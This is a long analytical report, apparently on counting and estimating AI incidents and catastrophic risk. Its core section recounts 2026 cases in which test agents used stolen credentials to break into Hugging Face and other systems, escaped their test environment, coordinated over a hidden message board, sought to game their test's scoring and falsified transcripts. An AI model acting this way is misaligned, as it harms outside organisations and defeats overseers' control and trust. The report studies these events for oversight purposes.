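The most relevant group of questions covers monitoring after release, including whether a developer discloses major security incidents and misuse. The average score was 43%, with IBM at 100%, OpenAI at 71%, Anthropic at 57% and Google at 43%. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. The average for usage information was lower, at 25%, and no company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model, so outsiders lack data on exposure as well as on incidents.

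The fall from 58 to 41 is less alarming than it looks, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the researchers deliberately made many of the others harder. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) put the fall in its headline in October, but the article also warns readers about the changed criteria.

The set of companies in the index changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new and scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the fall would be roughly half as large. The 12 companies other than IBM averaged 36. It is hard to say how much less open the industry became, although Meta and Mistral had large drops of 29 and 37 points.

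Even this index partly measures how much effort companies put into responding. The researchers sent each company its initial scores and invited corrections, and the average then rose by nearly 10 points. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare their own reports fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had prepared their own reports a year earlier. A lower score could therefore mean that a company published less or that its staff spent less time answering questions.

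Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. This difference does suggest deliberate withholding. Wan and colleagues observe that good capability results help sell a model, while results about risks could encourage lawsuits.

### Companies' reasons for caution

Companies have some legitimate reasons to say little. A full report on an agent's failure might reveal private data, details that could help attackers, or trade secrets such as parts of the agent's code. The 23 experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also worried that attackers would target the reporting system itself. That fear is reasonable, since many attackers would want to steal a central collection of successful attacks on AI agents.

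Companies that report openly also risk looking worse than their competitors. In the five-company example, a reader of the published figures would think each of the four companies with 16 reports was eight times as dangerous as the one with 2, even though all five had caused the same harm. A company might be willing to publish everything if its competitors had to do the same, but not if it had to go first.

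These reasons better justify leaving out some details than publishing nothing. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet each published enough about how it protects its model files from theft to earn the point on that question. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than its competitors and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies, and such developers tend to be more open.

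### What each remedy corrects

The usual proposals for better reporting address different problems:

| Remedy | Withholding | Weak detection | Favourable definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with access to logs | Yes | Yes, if auditors test the monitoring | Yes |
| Whistleblower channels | Yes | Only if staff know that monitoring is poor | Sometimes |
| Legal protection for companies that report | Yes | Partly, by making it safer to look | No |
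| Penalties for concealment | Yes, if discovery is likely | No, and they may discourage looking | Only if the law sets the definition |
| Outside detection | Yes, for visible harms | Yes, for visible harms | Yes, for visible harms |

**Audits** have the widest reach because an auditor can apply one definition to every company and measure how well each detects incidents. For example, an auditor could plant 20 realistic incidents in a company's logs. If the staff found 12, the detection rate would be about 60%, so 30 real incidents found that year would suggest a true total of about 50. The range would be wide, roughly 38 to 78, and the estimate would be too low if planted incidents were easier to spot than real ones. It would still be far better than assuming the company had found every incident.

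An audit is less useful if the company chooses the auditor and limits what the auditor can see. Outsiders often can't tell who the evaluators are. Only five of the 13 companies in the transparency index named the outside organisations they had contracted to evaluate risks.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows but won't disclose. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in its sample had suffered retaliation, and 13% had received death threats. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in over 40% of the cases. That figure probably understates how often fear deters people, because the sample includes only those who eventually spoke up. Financial incentives played a part in 27% of the cases, even though rewards were rarely available.

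The paper recommends rewards for whistleblowers, anonymous reporting and a ban on retaliation, which all seem sensible. But it notes that earlier whistleblower programmes started slowly, possibly because few people knew about them. If an AI programme started the same way, the number of reports would rise as more people learned about it, and an analyst could mistake that rise for an increase in harm. Tips are therefore better for deciding which company to investigate than for counting incidents.

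Protection from penalties makes it less risky for companies to report on themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safe harbours under which a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it could get a lower penalty or none, with exceptions for serious cases and bad faith. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) suggests similar protection for Indian telecoms companies that report in good faith, along with access to anonymised data from the rest of the industry. Both are proposals, so they don't show how many more incidents companies would report.

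Penalties work only if concealed incidents have a fair chance of coming to light. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that a concealed incident has a 10% chance of becoming public. If it does, the company pays the same $10 million plus a fine for concealment. Hiding the incident then costs

0.1 × ($10 million + fine)

on average, so the fine has to exceed $90 million before honesty is cheaper. If the chance of discovery were 50%, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough. A safe harbour helps as well. If it reduced the cost of admitting an incident to $4 million, the necessary fine at a 10% chance of discovery would fall from $90 million to $30 million.

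For comparison, *Whose Risks Count?* cites two settlements over disclosures to investors. Yahoo's successor company paid $35 million in 2018 for failing to disclose a massive data breach, and Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 for misleading investors about the misuse of user data. Penalties of this size might deter a company that expected to be caught, but probably not one that thought it had a good chance of avoiding detection.

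What the law punishes also matters. Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to fine companies for harm to the public, so that the harm becomes a financial risk that companies have to disclose to investors. This would help with the narrow definition of risk in SEC filings. But fining companies for harm also discourages them from admitting it, so there would have to be a separate penalty for concealment. A company can't be guilty of knowingly hiding an incident it never looked for, so regulators would also need a minimum standard for monitoring.

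### Outside detection and its limits

Users, security researchers, insurers and journalists can sometimes find incidents without the company's help, and their findings can be used to check its reports, as in capture–recapture. If outsiders independently found 10 incidents at a company and the company had reported 3 of them, its reporting rate would be about 30%, though with so few cases it could plausibly be from 11% to 60%. The rate would probably be lower for incidents that outsiders couldn't see, since a company has less reason to admit those.

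This check is most useful when another organisation is affected, as in the 2026 cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents gained access to outside systems. It can't detect an agent that deceives its developer during an internal test and never interacts with anything outside that test.

Insurance claims could provide a second source, as they did for Waymo. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers pool data from their policyholders with public records. It cites medicine's Closed Claims Project, which used pooled malpractice claims to improve practice and, according to the paper, helped to reduce deaths sharply. The paper's contributors include insurers, who would benefit from such a database, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad one. Claims would still miss people who were harmed but had no policy and no lawyer.

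### Whether new rules produce better reports

The best evidence for any of these remedies would be a rise in reporting after a rule changed, but the clearest example in securities law is discouraging. Companies' warnings about cybersecurity used to be associated with later breaches, so investors could learn from them. In 2011 the SEC issued guidance on cyber risks, which led more companies to include such warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed. *Whose Risks Count?* recounts that the association between warnings and breaches then weakened, so each warning became less informative.

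Disclosure can also grow without a new rule. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as an important risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, even though the SEC had declined to adopt specific rules for AI. If a rule had come into force in 2024, its supporters would surely have attributed the increase to it.

There is better evidence that disclosure can change behaviour. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed the gaps between groups in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. Both cases suggest that publicity makes companies more careful, but neither shows that it makes them report a larger share of their failures.

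Aviation is the usual model for encouraging reports. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU Regulation 376/2014, which combines a duty to report safety events with non-punitive treatment of those who report them. They don't give the number of reports before and after the regulation took effect. Those figures would be useful, but a researcher would have to adjust them for the number of flights and compare them with accidents, which are much harder to hide.

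*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for the rest, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), like CSET, favours a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. It suggests that reporting works better when those who report share an interest in the risk, or when a safe harbour protects them. Both conditions seem easier to meet for a new kind of attack that threatens every developer than for a harm that embarrasses only one.

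The aviation approach may not transfer easily, because a pilot is one of thousands, while an engineer who describes a failure at one of three leading AI developers may be easy to identify. Collecting reports from all the businesses that use AI agents would offer better anonymity, but those businesses know less about how the models work.

Even with these remedies, a change in one company's reporting can shift the total for a small group, so an analyst has to look at the companies separately. In the five-company example, the four companies that hadn't changed their reporting had 64 reports in both years, so the whole 21% rise came from the fifth. A regulator that can't publish figures for each company could still make this comparison privately, then publish the trend for companies whose monitoring and definitions had stayed the same, along with the number of those companies.

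## Comparing company and outside accounts of the 2026 AI security breaches

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts of the breach, and so did researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI. For most incidents the developer's account is the only detailed one, so this breach is a rare chance to see how much outside accounts add.

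### Dates and delays

The table lists 2026 cases in which a developer's agents reached real systems without authorisation. The OpenAI dates, except those for the Medicare case, come from its technical report of 26 August and a statement it published on 21 July and later updated (OpenAI, 2026). The Anthropic case is in Atherton's roundup of new AIID entries for May to July, which gives only one date for it.

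| Case | Event | Who noticed | Disclosed | Delay | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview posts details of a sandbox exploit on public websites | 7 April (AIID's date) | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | Anyone who saw the posts |
| OpenAI agents use exposed Hugging Face credentials | 26 May | An OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access around then | 26 August at the latest | Up to 92 days | Hugging Face |
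| OpenAI agent reaches Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September, to the government | 84 days | Presumably the government, from the portal's logs |
| OpenAI agents use four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face attack | From about 9 July | OpenAI, in its review | 28 July | About 19 days | The services' owners |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 and 10 days | Both companies, and METR and Redwood in part |

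This list is incomplete, since Anthropic's agents also gained access to outside systems in other cases. Atherton's roundup also has agent-related entries for Meta and Google, but they describe different problems. Meta's internal agent reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to Meta's own employees, and Google alleged that outsiders had used its Gemini model to build phishing sites. A total for "AI security breaches" could include all of these or only the cases where a company's agents gained access to outside systems, and that choice would change how the companies compare.

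The delay also depends on which event it is counted from. OpenAI went public one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, but 24 days after its monitoring first raised an alert, on 27 June, about agents taking the same cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system, and it resumed testing on 7 July with some new restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

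Even claims about who noticed the activity need careful reading. OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to its August report, the alert that started its investigation came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, and concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. That activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face.

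The Medicare case shows how long a breach can be missing from every count. On 28 July, OpenAI said its review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. The Australian government learned about the Medicare portal breach on 10 September, 15 days after OpenAI published its technical report, so a count of OpenAI's breaches that ended in August would have missed it.

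### Who had which records

| Account | Its own records | What came from others |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Platform logs, and agents' logs it recovered from an outside server | OpenAI's description of how the agents got out of their test environment |
| OpenAI | Agent transcripts, alerts and logs from its own systems | Hugging Face's confirmation of stolen credentials, and the METR and Redwood findings |
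| METR and Redwood | None | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and interviews with staff, all through OpenAI |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the most independent document because the company wrote it before it knew whose agents were responsible. It reported more than 17,000 recorded events and said the model behind them was unknown. Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July, and Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's figure of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. This count is more complete but comes from the same investigation, so it is not a second estimate. The timeline is also less independent than the disclosure, since it cites OpenAI's statement for the first stage of the attack and OpenAI says it contributed to the post-mortem.

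METR and Redwood count as one source because two METR researchers and one from Redwood wrote a single report together. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on Redwood's website as well. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the main model involved.

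OpenAI limited the outside reviewers to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the data they read came from those days. The Medicare case was too early to fall within either period. Their remit also excluded whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the damage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation would also look for causes in the model's training and could take months.

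The terms gave OpenAI a good deal of influence, because it could redact anything not public and it commented on several drafts. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues admit that a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. That access would be better, but the researchers did get unredacted transcripts, which is far more than outsiders usually get, and they explain their limits in detail.

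OpenAI used the researchers' findings in its own report. The researchers had not seen that report and did not check its claims. Because both reports were published on the same day, a reader could easily mistake them for two separate confirmations of the same facts.

### About 1,200 agents and about 700 participants

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they left messages for one another on an improvised message board. Wijk and colleagues say that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

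The first figure almost certainly comes from a text search. OpenAI searched its test transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address and found 1,196 that contained it. Of these, 1,074 were from an unreleased research model and 122 were from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. To check whether the search had missed many agents, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to its writer. They traced 99 to an agent in their transcripts, which gives a 95% interval of about 95% to nearly 100% for the share of the board's messages that could be traced this way.

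This check works like capture–recapture applied to messages, and it has a similar weakness. An agent that posted 500 messages was 500 times as likely to be in the sample as one that posted a single message, so the result is weak evidence about agents that posted little. The check also covers only the main board, though the researchers think other channels carried a small minority of the communication.

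The check mattered because OpenAI's first selection, about 285 transcripts it had picked for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity by OpenAI's later estimate. After Wijk and colleagues warned in a draft that they might be missing important events, OpenAI invited them back and supplied the larger set. If they had published in early August, any count of agents would have been far too low.

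The figure of 700 is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly acted in support of the attack, such as by looking for exposed credentials. The count therefore includes agents that never got into Hugging Face's systems. The report also says that over 90% of agents on the board participated, which seems to conflict with 700 out of 1,200, or 58%. The higher figure apparently refers to agents active at the height of the attack.

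Using Sol as the reader is awkward because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. It also made ordinary mistakes. When they had it look for transcripts that agents had falsified, it found 96 but missed at least one they already knew about. All the falsification they saw was small and obvious.

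Recounting with another developer's model would be a useful check. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse its own logs, partly because commercial models had refused the work. But only OpenAI can give others access to its transcripts, so for now nobody outside the company can reproduce either figure.

### Agreement from separate records

Some of the agreement between the accounts is real corroboration. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked, it learned that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Each company had found its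 evidence before they shared their findings, so it is very unlikely that they were investigating different attacks.

The timing matches too. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions Hugging Face reconstructed for each day:

| | 9 July | 10 July | 11 July | 12 July | 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3,779 | 1,135 | 7,677 | 3,892 | 1,130 |

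In the records from Hugging Face and a server outside both companies, about 44% of the actions fell on 11 July. The agents' messages in OpenAI's data peaked on the same day. The transcripts also show agents losing access on 13 July, when Hugging Face says it cut them off. Because the two sets of records came from separate sources, a fault in either company's logs would not explain the match.

None of this confirms the figure of 700 agents, because Hugging Face counted actions rather than agents. Dividing the 17,600 actions by 700 gives about 25 per agent, but that average is meaningless because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover, and nearly 5,000 of them came before the main attack on 11 July.

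The accounts disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI said in its July statement that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Hugging Face presented the same motive as an inference in its timeline, which came out six days later and so may partly repeat OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. According to the transcripts, the agents had by 9 July worked out how to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

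Wijk and colleagues are more convincing here. Agents that already had the answers would have gained little by stealing them, and the researchers could read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face could see only what the agents did. Sol's summaries may still have made the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

Hugging Face's description of the damage also differs between copies of its timeline. In Schneier's copy, the agents accessed five customer datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the tests. Skybrian's repost, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, states that the five datasets held test solutions. Hugging Face seems to have edited the page, so anyone who cites it should keep a dated copy.

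### One breach, many totals

The breach gives very different totals depending on the unit:

| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Outside companies with a platform-level breach | 1 |
| AIID entries in the May–July roundup | 1 |
| Models involved | 2 |
| Outside services on which agents accessed accounts or systems | 5 |
| Public accounts by 26 August | At least 7 |
| Agents that took part | About 700 |
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 |
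| Actions that Hugging Face recovered | About 17,600 |
| Messages and files on the board | Over 70,000 |

The seven public accounts are two from Hugging Face (16 and 27 July), four from OpenAI (21 and 28 July, a conference talk on 5 August and the August report) and one by Wijk and colleagues. The tests are also hard to count because OpenAI ran several large experiments with a single benchmark, ExploitGym. The attack could therefore belong to one test, several tests or tens of thousands of runs.

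The unit also determines how much the next case changes the count. Adding the Medicare portal doubles the number of organisations breached, from one to two, but raises the number of agents by about 0.1% if a single agent was responsible.

The most sensible unit for estimating harm is one incident per organisation attacked. The 700 agents' failures were not independent, because the agents recruited one another through the board. If the first few had never found a way to communicate, the total might have been close to zero.

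AIID used a single entry, Incident 1604, dated 11 July. If its editors had created one for every participating agent, the roundup would have had about 847 new incidents instead of 148, most of them from one weekend. Atherton notes that several agent cases from late July were processed after the cutoff and would appear in the next roundup.

The Medicare case could not have been in that roundup either, because it was still secret. The OECD monitor's 10 November entry on Australia's planned AI regulator appears to concern the same breach, which happened 145 days earlier.

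Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security testing company, as separate from the Hugging Face breach. These incidents should therefore have their own entries, even if newspapers cover them in the same article.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in a cybersecurity test. They occurred in 10 of its 122 runs, a rate of 8.2%. With *p* = 10/122, *n* = 122 and *z* = 1.96, the usual formula for a 95% interval with few cases (Wilson's) is

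(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

which gives about 4.5% to 14.4%.

Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives an average of about 16 actions per 100 runs, which is nearly twice the percentage of runs with a problem. An agent that breaks one rule may well break another in the same run, so the 10 runs with a problem are the better basis for an interval.

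The calculation is possible because the institute knows how many runs had no unsanctioned action. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched in July, and Wijk and colleagues could say only that there were at least tens of thousands. The 700 participants would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents, or 0.8% of 90,000. Even the exact number would not justify an interval like the institute's, because that formula assumes runs do not influence one another.

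The 122 runs may not be fully independent either, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to go wrong in the same way. If they contained only as much information as 61 independent runs, the interval would widen to roughly 3.6% to 17.8%.

The 8.2% rate applies to a cybersecurity test, not to ordinary use. Such tests give an agent tools and goals that few customers would, and developers often switch off safeguards for them, as OpenAI did in July. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The same model could have a much lower rate on a test with fewer tasks that can't be solved as intended.

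The 8.2% rate gives no basis for predicting that 82,000 of a million customer sessions would include unsanctioned actions. Estimating the ordinary rate would require a random sample of real sessions and the same definition of an unsanctioned action.

The institute's figure is better for comparing models on the same tasks under the same conditions, though 122 runs are too few to detect small differences. If a newer model took unsanctioned actions in 4 of 122 runs instead of 10, the drop could still be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.10).

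## Estimating catastrophes with few or no past cases

None of the 2026 breaches was a catastrophe, and nobody has documented an AI system killing people on the scale of a war or a pandemic. Anyone estimating the risk of such an event has to work from a record with no cases or use other evidence instead.

### Four years without a catastrophe

Suppose that catastrophes happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year (a Poisson process). The probability of having none in *n* years is then *e*^(−λ*n*). The highest rate that would still leave the record empty at least 5% of the time is

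λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so general-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. Four years without a catastrophe are compatible with any rate up to 3/4, or 0.75, catastrophes a year.

| Years without a catastrophe | Upper bound, per year | Chance of at least one next year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 26% |
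| 30 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 1% |

This is only an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a single estimate by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a catastrophe and one without. After *n* years without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), or 17% after four years. Starting the count in 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests, gives 14 years without a catastrophe and a chance of 6%, and neither starting date is obviously right.

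Even the upper bound assumes a constant rate, which is hard to believe for AI. Suppose instead that the danger is proportional to use, and that use has doubled every year. If the first year's use is 1 unit, use over the four years totals 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the upper bound is 3/15 = 0.2 catastrophes per unit. Next year's use will be 16 units, so the upper bound for that year alone is 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 catastrophes, even though none occurred in the first four years.

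New models weaken the bound further. If the latest generation can do things that earlier ones couldn't, only its own record counts, and three months without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 12 a year. Better safeguards could also have made the newest models less dangerous than the old record suggests. The record is no help in estimating the risk of human extinction, because anyone alive to check it would find no past extinctions, whatever the risk had been.

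Whether there are any past cases also depends on how a catastrophe is defined. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They originally planned to count financial losses above $10 billion as catastrophic, but raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks were already estimated to cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. California's reporting law uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion.

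### When a few events cause most of the harm

Average harm per past incident predicts future harm poorly if rare, enormous events cause most of the harm. Deaths in wars and epidemics roughly follow this pattern, which statisticians call a heavy tail. In a simple version, the chance that a fatal incident kills more than *x* people is *x*^(−α), and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The figures below use two invented values of α.

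| | α = 1.1 | α = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median deaths per incident | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Mean deaths per incident | 11 | 4.3 |
| Incidents with more than 1,000 deaths | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Share of all deaths from those incidents | 50% | 13% |
| Incidents with more than 1 million deaths | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 63 million |

With α = 1.1, there is an 83% chance that a list of 362 fatal incidents would include none with more than 1,000 deaths. The average on a list without one would be around 5.5 deaths, half the true mean of 11. An insurer that based its prices on that average would do well in most years but go bankrupt when a very large incident occurred.

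A small database isn't enough to tell the two columns apart either. The standard error of α is about α/√*n*, so an estimate of 1.1 from 100 incidents has a 95% range of about 0.9 to 1.3. At the top of that range, an incident with a million deaths is 16 times less likely than at 1.1. At 1 or below, the formula gives an infinite mean, and the real average depends on the size of the largest possible disaster. Nobody has shown that harm from AI follows this formula, but it can't be ruled out from a database of mostly small incidents.

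### Near misses and precursors

A near miss shows that the first part of a dangerous sequence can happen. To estimate the rate of catastrophes, an analyst multiplies the number of near misses a year by the probability that a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

If 5 similar near misses have all ended without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the probability that such a near miss becomes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 near misses without a catastrophe. Only a handful of break-ins by AI agents are known, so the bound for them is much closer to 45% than to 1%.

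Nuclear engineers have a way round this. When a safety system fails at an American power plant, analysts calculate the chance that the remaining systems would also have failed and let the reactor core melt. They call such an event a precursor. Suppose that 100 years of reactor operation include ten precursors with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage and one with a 1 in 50 chance. The expected number of accidents is

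10 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.03,

or 0.0003 per reactor-year, even though none occurred. The single worst precursor accounts for two-thirds of the total, so counting the eleven events equally would miss most of the information.

The method works because engineers know the plant's design and have failure rates for its pumps and generators. Nobody has comparable rates for the safeguards around an AI agent. Those safeguards also may not fail independently, since an agent that has learned to deceive one monitoring system could well deceive the next in the same way.

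### Minor accidents and major ones

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every workplace accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many managers have since assumed that halving minor accidents would also halve major ones. Safety researchers later found that the ratio varies widely between industries and kinds of accident.

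The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, is the usual warning against judging catastrophic risk from minor incidents. An independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Slips and falls have mostly different causes from a tower overflowing with flammable liquid, so preventing them did nothing to prevent the explosion.

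Minor accidents predict major ones better when both have the same causes and must get past the same safeguards. Car crashes meet this condition fairly well, but even there the ratio of serious to minor crashes can change with the driver. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, while the insurance institute's study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. If both are right and apply to the same roads, a Waymo crash is about a fifth as likely to be serious as a human driver's (0.06/0.32 = 0.19). Applying the human ratio to Waymo's minor crashes would then predict about five times too many serious ones.

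A rise in small thefts by AI agents with stolen credentials would be a reason to expect larger thefts. But halving the number of deepfake scams would not make an AI-assisted bioweapon any less likely, so AIID's annual total is weak evidence about catastrophes.

### Capability tests and chains of probabilities

Developers and government institutes can run capability tests before anything has gone wrong. They give a model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and record how often it succeeds. A success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but not how often anyone will ask it to or whether real defences would stop the attack. A failure is weak evidence of safety, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts.

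Analysts therefore often use test results as one step in a longer chain. To estimate the chance that an AI agent causes a catastrophic attack on infrastructure within five years, someone might multiply three probabilities:

1. An agent capable of such an attack exists.
2. Such an agent attempts one, whether or not a person told it to.
3. Defences fail to stop the attempt before it becomes a catastrophe.

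The second probability is conditional on the first step happening, and the third is conditional on the first two steps happening. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 10%, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%. The next table varies one input at a time, then all three together.

| Input varied | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agent | 20% | 0.2% | 80% | 0.8% |
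| Attempt | 1% | 0.05% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Defences fail | 1% | 0.05% | 30% | 1.5% |
| All three | | 0.002% | | 12% |

None of these inputs is absurd, yet the highest result is 6,000 times the lowest. Mengesha and colleagues would give no answer once the results differed by a factor of 100.

All three inputs are unlikely to be too low or too high at once unless their errors are related. Suppose the low, middle and high values of each input are equally likely. If the inputs vary independently, the average result is 1.4%. If they always move together, because an analyst who is wrong about one is wrong about all three in the same direction, the average is 4.2%. Both averages are well above the 0.5% that the middle values give.

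The "defences fail" figure is especially easy to get wrong. If defences fail 10% of the time against today's agents but 40% of the time against an agent capable of a catastrophic attack, the overall estimate rises from 0.5% to 2%. Repeated attempts also raise the risk, since an attack with a 1% chance of success has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

A chain is still useful for showing which input matters most. In this example, the "attempt" step affects the estimate most, so better evidence about agents' behaviour would help more than another capability test. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has developed this use of chains. From May 2022 to October 2023, it interviewed 24 participants, most of them experts, to test "conditional trees", which link questions about nearer events to the probability of a later disaster.

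### Forecasters who did not converge

The record of past cases and the substitutes for it are both weak, so many discussions of catastrophic AI risk rely on experts' own probability estimates. These estimates would be more persuasive if well-informed people arrived at similar numbers.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether they do. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with payments for good arguments. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the third from *Summary of posts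 on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

| By 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI and least on nuclear war. Few people changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more on distant questions, where they were less likely to be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These people also overestimated how worried the others were.

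The format may have contributed too. Several participants complained about slow exchanges of written comments, and one wanted calls to explore disagreements properly.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and more contact between participants. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, held video calls and learned to summarise one another's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics'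 at the start and 167 times at the end. Many participants said the arguments were not why they changed their estimates.

The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of this gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The useful result is that the gap shrank little, even though both sides understood each other.

The groups agreed on some important questions. Both expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

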